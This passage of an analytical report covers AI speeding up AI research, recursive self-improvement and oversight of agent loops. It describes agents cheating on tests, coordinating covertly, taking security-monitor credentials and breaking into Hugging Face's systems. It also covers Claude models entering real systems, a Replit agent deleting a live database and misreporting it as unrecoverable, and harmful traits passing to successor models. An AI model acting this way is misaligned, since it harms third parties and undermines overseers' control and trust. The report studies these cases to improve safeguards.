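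In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

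A model's ability to choose the next research step is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models to suggest a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes without being ready to replace the researcher.

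### METR's estimate from inside the company

These figures show that Claude does much of the work, but they don't measure how much faster the models improve as a result. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to investigate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

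METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
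| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how task difficulty varies. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9, whose low end would mean hardly any acceleration, better reflects what the benchmarks can establish.

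Data from unreleased models strengthened the evidence for acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it hard to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The data from public models alone had left room for that explanation.

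METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If this means 80% of the extra speed, and the rate of progress has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But the 80% is a subjective estimate, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

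Outsiders can't check this part of the assessment. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR relies on companies for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged this pressure, noting that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

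### Another explanation for the acceleration

In 2024, developers began training models to reason before they answer, and this change could also have produced much of the speed-up. Epoch AI found that reasoning models made a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Three of its four measures showed acceleration, but several other curves also fitted each of them well.

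The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that timing supports this explanation. In 2024, when coding agents were still poor, OpenAI introduced reasoning models and its models began improving about twice as fast. Anthropic's models show a similar change in late 2025. If reasoning training caused the first change, it may also have caused the second. If coding agents had since doubled the rate again across the industry, leading models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, which nostalgebraist does not see.

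This is the strongest public argument against METR's 80%, because reasoning training can explain both a single jump and a lasting increase in speed. METR partly agrees. According to Brinsa, METR attributed much of the initial speed-up in late 2025 to causes other than AI, and thought AI became the main cause only later. The disagreement is therefore about 2026, which is also the period for which the redacted evidence matters most. A second acceleration at OpenAI, whose staff also use agents heavily, would support METR's explanation. If Anthropic's rate stayed at its new level while its agents kept improving, that would support nostalgebraist's.

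### How much faster the researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes METR's estimate as roughly right and calculates what it implies about research labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. Suppose that growth in computing power produced a share c of earlier progress, and better methods produced the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, methods must improve x times as fast, where:

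c + (1 − c)x = 2

The value of x is 2.5 if c is one third and 3 if c is one half. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

Better methods in turn come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of each:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

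Without extra computing power, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps rising. Cotra's final estimate is that AI now has the same effect as making every researcher at Anthropic work about ten times as fast, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

That is close to what staff reported in informal polls in October, when they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But METR considered these polls very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of such effects. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*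 gives a best guess of 1.55 times for the true speed-up. If the October answers were inflated by the same proportion, the true figure would be between four and five times rather than 12. By the square-root rule, that would still be enough to double the rate at which methods improve, but methods would need to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.

Experiments with other programmers show much smaller effects. METR (2026) estimated that AI tools in late 2025 cut the time open-source developers spent on tasks by 18% in one group and 4% in another. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. The experiment probably missed the largest gains, because some developers withheld tasks they would not do without AI. The tools were also a year older than those in the October poll, so the experiment is better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about Anthropic's current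 speed.

### When progress would feed on itself

A company can double its speed once without starting a runaway process. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, even as the easy ideas run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a model of this feedback. The basic condition for sustained acceleration takes only a few lines of algebra.

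Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Let E be the total research effort so far, and let r be the number of times S doubles when E doubles. If both start at 1, then S = Eʳ. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that research speed is proportional to S:

rate of research = S = Eʳ

growth rate of S = r × Eʳ⁻¹

Because E only increases, the growth rate rises over time if r is above 1, stays the same if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

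The difference can be seen over three rounds of research, each of which doubles the total effort so far. The second round therefore needs twice as much work as the first, and the third needs four times as much. The first round takes 12 months, and for simplicity, research speed changes only at the end of a round.

| Round | Work needed | Research speed, r = 0.7 | Duration, r = 0.7 | Research speed, r = 1.3 | Duration, r = 1.3 |
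|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 12.0 months | 1.00 | 12.0 months |
| 2 | 2 | 1.62 | 14.8 months | 2.46 | 9.7 months |
| 3 | 4 | 2.64 | 18.2 months | 6.06 | 7.9 months |

With r = 0.7, the AI researchers get faster, but the work needed for each round grows faster than they do, so software keeps improving without limit but more and more slowly. With r = 1.3, each round takes about 81% as long as the one before, and infinitely many rounds would fit into a little over five years. That is impossible, so something outside the equation would have to slow the process before then. The practical question is how much the software would improve before that happened.

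METR's estimate does not show that r is above 1. Anthropic's researchers are people with AI tools, and adding a lot of labour can double the speed of research even if r is low. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of the current acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, assuming that the acceleration compounds. That assumption is the weak point, because it presupposes feedback that the equation leaves open.

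### Computing power, waiting time and judgement

In the equation, research speeds up in proportion to improvements in software, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, and the company gets no new chips. If S doubles the amount of AI labour, research speed rises only by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. With r = 1.3, the three rounds would take 12, 15.3 and 19.5 months, so progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

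This may be too pessimistic, because better software can also reduce the computing power that each experiment needs. If a training method needs half as much, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. But some methods work only at large scale, and small experiments can't show whether they will. Davidson thinks that the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks, since it happened without faster growth in training compute. The bottleneck could still appear later, when there is much more AI labour for each chip.

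*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This finding is significant because METR saw the internal data, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which obstacles METR considered.

Experiments also take time that extra labour can't remove. A research project might take ten days: four to write the code, three to wait for the training run, two to decide what to test and one to review the work. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 days, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Even if AI did everything except the training run instantly, the project would take three days, a speed-up of 3.3 times. A company can run several projects at once, but that takes more chips.

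This pattern, known in computing as Amdahl's law, has already appeared at Anthropic. Code now arrives faster than people can review it, and staff have more ideas than they can pursue. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. The extra experiments are a real gain, but someone still has to decide which results to believe.

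Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the work people still do, choosing problems and recognising dead ends, may matter most. They reply that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements, which need less of this judgement, and they expect models' judgement to improve. Their reply is reasonable while a company is improving known methods, but less so if further progress needs a new idea. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Bot Mutiny reports that researchers described early signs of such work.

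### How flaws could reach a successor

The same loop can pass on faults as well as improvements, and the best-documented route is training data. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the software removed the written workflow from the main agent's prompt before training, yet the second successor used sub-agents in 87 of 110 runs, compared with one run for the original. Training on records of the model's own work had moved a behaviour from the scaffold into the weights. The researchers wanted that habit, but the same method could also pass on unwanted ones.

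Researchers have also shown that models can pass unwanted traits to their successors. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, self-training made models less safe, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and other researchers had a model with a certain trait write lists of numbers, filtered the lists, and trained a second model on them. The second model tended to acquire the trait. In one version, the first model had learned harmful behaviour, and the second picked up some of it from numbers that looked harmless. The effect depended on both models having started from the same or closely matched weights, so it is a greater concern when a company trains an existing model further than when it trains a new one from scratch.

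Selecting an agent's best runs for training can make a fault more common in the training data. Suppose that 2% of the runs cheat, and that the cheating runs always get the highest scores. If the software keeps only the top-scoring tenth, 20% of the training examples will show cheating. Lee and colleagues' system kept 15 of every 18 runs, which would raise the share only to 2.4%, but a developer looking for the best examples might select much more strictly.

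A fault could also pass to the successor through code. An agent might write a data filter that accidentally removes the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The successor would then be less safe even if the agent itself behaved perfectly. Review by another model would catch some of these faults but not all. Anthropic estimates that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Those were ordinary software bugs, and a bug in a data filter might be harder to notice because the training run would finish normally.

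Evaluations are a more troubling route, because a faulty test can hide faults that come through the other two. If a model misclassifies some kind of insecure code as safe, it may write that code, approve it in review and fail to test for it in its successor. Lee and colleagues' model judged its own training examples, and at the start it disagreed with the outside judges 27% of the time. Agreement rose in later cycles, so self-judgement did not lead to a collapse in that experiment. But the experiment is weak evidence about safety, because it covered only two cycles on a few research tasks and did not measure safety.

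The idea that faults would build up over many generations is still a conjecture. Favaro and Clark suggest that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors. They also consider the opposite, that well-aligned models would find better ways to align the next ones. Neither the experiments on numbers nor those on self-training followed a trait through a long series of successors at an AI company.

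A simple calculation shows what the outcome would depend on. Let fₙ be the share of runs in which generation n shows a fault, let k be the factor by which building the next generation multiplies it, and let e be the rate at which new faults enter:

fₙ₊₁ = k fₙ + e

If k is 0.5 and e is 0.1%, the fault rate settles at 0.2%. If k is 1.5, a fault rate that starts at 0.1% reaches about 5.8% after ten generations, even if no new faults enter. Safety training and outside tests lower k, while selecting examples that contain the fault raises it. Developers could estimate k by running the same tests on several generations, provided that the tested models did not write those tests.

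## Do tests and oversight designed for single calls work for loops?

To test single calls, a developer sends a model a set of prompts and counts the bad answers. A person can still decide not to use a dangerous answer. Someone overseeing an agent has to judge thousands of actions, and many of them take effect before anyone reviews them. The agent may also have gained new notes or tools since its last test.

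### What a sample of answers can miss

If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is seriously harmful, it takes a seriously harmful action every five days on average. A reviewer who reads 100 separate answers has about a 1% chance of finding a seriously harmful one, even if the answers go wrong as often as the actions do. Finding none in 100 answers cannot rule out a rate as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate this agent would take about 60 seriously harmful actions a day.

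The reviewer would have to read about 30,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that caused serious harm. That is 15 days of the agent's work, in which it would have caused about three such harms. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that answers 2,000 people a day, so this alone doesn't make loops a special case.

A larger sample doesn't help much, however, when the harm is spread over several actions. For example, an agent repairing a login page might copy an error log into its notes and accidentally include a customer's password. An hour later, it posts the notes on a public forum to ask for help. The first action looks like ordinary debugging, and a reviewer who sees only the second may not recognise the password. To catch the leak reliably, someone has to follow the information from one action to the next.

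A test result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after it saved lessons from its own work, so a test run before then would have overstated its later safety.

The obvious remedy is to test whole runs, with the memory and tools the agent will have when deployed. AISI and Gray Swan already do this when they look for cheating. But testing a loop requires letting the agent act, so the test can cause harm, as happened in the best-documented incidents of 2026.

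### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, first on the internet and then inside other companies' systems.

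Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Within OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

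The first sign came on 12 May, during training, when an agent left a harmless-looking note on a shared service asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were supposed to work separately, but such notes grew into a message board where they exchanged discoveries and divided up the work. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, along with internet access that the agents weren't supposed to have. The leaders who handled the service's outage in early July didn't know about the board. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had made a new one. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack.

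This failure required looping. A single call could have written part of an attack as text, but the agents had to try things, read the results and try again over several days. They also created something close to a memory across tasks, which OpenAI hadn't given them. A new run could read the board and continue where another agent had stopped.

The loops also had no good way to end. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board during the incident came from this group. Most of the agents had already found the hidden answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without raising their scores.

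One agent stopped after reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. A test of either agent alone might have missed this failure. The group didn't sway every agent, since others read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

Training also mattered. OpenAI found that its agents cheated in increasingly elaborate ways during one of the training runs behind the model, and that training reinforced the cheating. The scaffold made an even clearer difference. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and instructions. The product was safer than the test setup in this case, but a developer who tests only a scaffold under which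 the model behaves well could miss dangerous behavior that appears under others.

The incident doesn't show that checks on separate actions fail, because OpenAI hadn't applied its usual ones to this test. Its automatic reviewer, later run on some of the records, flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitor's detection of this behaviour.

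### Claude's break-ins during tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

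In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Its first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Reading a sample by hand would have worked even worse. If each of the first three incidents occupied a single run, a reviewer reading transcripts at random would have needed to read about 89,000 of the 141,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

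These break-ins also needed a loop with tools, since a model that only produced text could not have entered anyone's system. But the main known cause was an ordinary human mistake about a network connection, and the failure did not depend on self-rewriting. A sceptic could fairly call this a familiar kind of accident involving a more capable program.

Better isolation wouldn't have prevented every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In both sets of tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking so that the testers could measure their full ability. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often released products do this.

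### A deleted database

A deployed coding agent made a much simpler error a year earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent and posting about the work online. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it ran a database command that deleted live records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered the records from an earlier version of the database.

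Looping contributed less here than the agent's permission to change live data while building an application. The agent was reacting to the results of its earlier queries, but one command deleted the data, and any software that automatically carried out a single model output could have done the same. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which would have prevented the deletion however many steps the agent had taken.

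### What company rules count as a change

Three leading developers have voluntary frameworks that tie safety measures to what their models can do. Each includes a threshold for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research.

| Framework | Self-improvement threshold | What prompts a new assessment | Does a scaffold change count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4) | A model that could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress due substantially to AI | New models and periodic risk reports | Through its effect on capability or pace |
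| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, or that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | A new frontier model, or a later version with a material gain in ability | Not clearly, if the model stays the same |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | High: like giving each researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | New frontier models, agents that substantially extend the frontier, and significant changes in how a model is deployed | Yes, if it is significant enough |

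Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that such frameworks test models with good scaffolds but schedule reassessment around training, so a scaffold rewritten between assessments goes unexamined. This is not entirely true of OpenAI's rules, which cover some agents and new features even when the model is unchanged. But someone still has to notice that a change is significant. If an agent makes a small edit to its scaffold each day for a month, the scaffold could change a great deal without any one edit seeming to need a new assessment.

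The thresholds also differ in what they measure. A doubling in the speed of progress would meet Anthropic's second test but fall far short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. Both tests depend on the results of research, so a company might not know it has crossed a threshold until well afterwards.

Anthropic's recent experience shows how hard it is to apply such a threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing response as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

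In the next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

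No current measurement can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic's acceleration shows. Anthropic's policy allows for this by letting the company act on what it expects as well as what it observes. On 10 November, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met it. According to Zinner, Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

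Relying on expectations lets a company respond sooner, but outsiders can't check the decision without seeing the forecasts. METR had to leave forecasts for future models out of its public assessment because Anthropic redacted them. In its filing, Anthropic does not say which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

The company has also changed the rules several times. It released the first version of the policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), and three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Revisions can correct a badly chosen threshold, but compliance is harder to judge when a company revises a threshold as it gets close to reaching it.

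Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Zinner explains that the policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and systematically testing the models' alignment. These measures suit loops better than another set of test prompts would, because they cover what agents do inside the company.

Anthropic later went further and paused general release of new advanced models, according to a 30 November report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A pause on releases does not by itself limit the agents a company uses internally, where most of the work on successor models takes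 place.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a one-month period, rather than assessing one model at its release. This kind of assessment can account for new scaffolds and permissions even if no new model appears. But it needs far more access than a test of a public model, and the companies have to agree to give it.

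### What the law requires after release

Legal duties also depend on what counts as a change. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice for these providers, published in July 2025, lists access to additional tools among the changes that can call for an updated risk report. This provision comes closer to covering scaffold changes than a rule about retraining would.

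The Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Their human overseers must be able to interrupt them, and a substantial modification after sale requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial. An agent that edits its own tools might avoid reassessment if its provider had described the permitted edits beforehand, but not if it went beyond them. Most general coding agents are not in the high-risk class.

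The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It isn't obvious how this applies to a laboratory test in which agents enter a real company's systems without anyone intending it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report before they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Each developer's framework must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. The law defines frontier models by the computing power used in training, so it applies more clearly to new weights than to a new scaffold. But it also requires developers to address risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

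Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, though a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls can qualify in some circumstances. Stolen credentials and copied code might not meet either definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

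### Ordinary safeguards and their costs

Most of the useful measures come from ordinary software engineering, and operators can adopt them without waiting for a regulator, though cost is the main difficulty.

Limited permissions do the most to reduce the harm from a single mistake. For example, an agent without write access to the live database cannot delete it. Among the actions an agent does need to take, the operator can require approval for only those that are hard to undo. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would need 16 approvals, which would take about half an hour at two minutes each. Approving every action would take nearly 17 hours, even at 30 seconds each.

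The saving depends on recognising irreversible actions correctly. The agent asked to publish its notes, which might look reversible because it can delete the post later, but by then someone may have copied the password. A person overseeing 100 such agents would also face 1,600 approval requests a day and would probably start accepting them without much thought.

**Step and spending limits** stop a loop that can't succeed honestly. They would have helped with OpenAI's impossible tasks, because agents that used an exceptional amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the break-in. But strict limits also end useful long jobs. Limiting each run isn't enough if state carries over, because the next agent can continue from the last one's notes. Operators also need to limit the total effort on a task, and agents should be allowed to report that they can't finish. OpenAI now trains its models to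 stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible.

**Monitoring** can cover far more actions than a person can read. Suppose an automatic monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions in the example of 2,000 actions a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about two false alarms a day and one correct alarm every five or six days. One person can investigate that many, but an operator with 1,000 agents would get about 2,000 false alarms a day.

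Staff also have to respond fast enough. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that time, the example agent would take about 40 more actions. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. That would be faster, but false alarms would interrupt legitimate work.

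Records and monitors should be out of the agent's reach. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an agent removed the markers that its checker relied on, and OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a security monitor. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts.

**Versioned scaffolds** apply the same principle to the agent itself. The operator saves each version of the instructions, memory, tools and control code, and records which version produced each action. If the agent starts granting unreasonable refunds, the operator can find the lesson that caused this and restore an earlier version. But full copies of an agent's memory may contain customers' private information, and restoring an earlier version also discards useful lessons learned since.

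**Retesting after changes** is the hardest measure to afford. To show with 95% confidence that an agent seriously misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 actions, a tester needs to observe about 30,000 actions with no serious misbehavior. Fifteen copies of the agent could complete that test in a day. At an assumed five cents an action, it would cost $1,500, which is cheap for a company releasing one product to many customers. But if the agent edits its own skills every day, the operator needs a new test every day. If each of 10,000 customers has an agent with its own memory, testing each agent once would cost $15 million.

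A more practical policy is to match the test to the change. An edit that affects permissions, stopping rules or monitoring should wait for a full test and a person's approval. A new note in memory might need only an automatic check and a short set of tasks that the agent has handled safely. The short test will miss rare failures and harmful combinations of notes, so operators should also regularly run the full test on a sample of agents that have been in use for months.

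Stronger safeguards can delay research as well as products. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security and alignment work, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It described the cost and delay as significant. Better isolation and monitoring in May might have prevented the break-in at a lower cost.

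## Is looping a difference in kind or only in degree?

People on both sides of this question accept most of the same facts, including that agents act on their own outputs, keep notes and sometimes cheat. They disagree about whether looping adds a way of causing harm that single calls lack, or only makes familiar harms more common. If it only makes familiar harms more common, developers can apply their existing safeguards for models and software more often. Those safeguards may have gaps if looping adds a new way of causing harm.

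### The argument for a difference in kind

The argument has four premises:

1. A loop has feedback, persistence and action, and can sometimes change itself. No single call has these properties.
2. These properties cause harms that separate calls of the same quality would not.
3. An agent that changes itself is no longer the system that people tested.
4. Improvement that feeds on itself could outrun people's ability to respond.

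By definition, a single model call does not feed any results back to the model or save anything for later calls. But it can still lead to action, because a program can run a command taken directly from the output, and one command was enough to delete Jason Lemkin's database.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics that increase it: how far a system can reach a goal without being told how, how much it affects the world without a person in between, how far it acts as if it had a measurable objective, and how far its decisions depend on one another over time. A search engine leaves its user to choose and read the papers for a literature review, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. The paper doesn't count a factory robot as an agent, even though it may run for months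 without an operator, because the robot does only the job its designers laid out.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also describes a sliding scale, but argues against developing agents at its top level.

| Level | What the model decides | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | People |
| Router | Which of two set paths to follow | People decide how each path works, the system decides when to use it |
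| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | People decide what the program does, the system decides how |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | People decide which functions exist, the system decides the rest |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

The loop appears at the fourth level, where the example code repeats a step until the model's output ends the loop. The example for the fifth level has no loop. It writes code from a user's request and runs it once. Mitchell and colleagues are therefore most worried about unrestricted code, which a single call can also produce. A defender of the first premise can reply that the combination matters, since an agent that writes code in a loop can check what the code did and try again. This is a good reply, but the defender who makes it gives up the claim that every one of these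 properties belongs only to loops.

The claim about harm is stronger. Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations which look safe one at a time could combine into something harmful, and Chan and colleagues add that studying one decision will probably not explain a long plan. The harm comes from connecting the calls, whether a person or software connects them. A sceptic can object that a person could cause the same harm with single calls by pasting each answer into the next prompt, but that person would be running a loop by hand. They would also be sure to see every answer, and automating the loop removes that safeguard.

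Mitchell and colleagues' analysis gives this premise only partial support. They consider 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For seven of them, they trace at least some of the risk to the underlying model, so that risk exists at every level of autonomy. For three, more autonomy brings both risks and benefits. They find a risk that simply grows with autonomy, which is a difference in degree, only for flexibility, privacy, safety and security. Security comes closest to a difference in kind. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code could open a gap that no developer foresaw. These are reasoned judgements based on product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and the paper does not measure how often such harms occur.

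The third premise is that a test result stops applying once an agent has changed itself. All software changes after testing, and companies deal with this by testing each update, which someone can hold back until it passes. With OpenClaw's learned skills, nobody decides when to release a change unless the owner restores the approval step, so the gap between the tested agent and the running one comes partly from a product setting. Self-change makes the problem more frequent and removes people's control over when changes take effect, but an operator can often restore that control.

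### Whether improvement could outrun the response

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the best-known recent case for the fourth premise. Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. Left unchecked, this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Amodei's second reason for concern is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei fears that a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could take over many of the internet's computers within 6 to 12 months.

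The essay proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic has committed to the first. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two would be useful now because today's models are capable enough to study.

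*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that observers questioned the company's motives for an earlier warning because it came a week after Anthropic had filed confidential papers for its share sale. In that warning, the company supported a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped on the same terms. A commercial motive is a good reason to look for outside evidence, though it doesn't make the warning false. The 6-to-12-month figure is one executive's guess about future models, and the Hugging Face incident can't confirm it.

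A deeper objection is that self-improvement will slow down by itself. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

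- A claim this extraordinary needs equally strong evidence.
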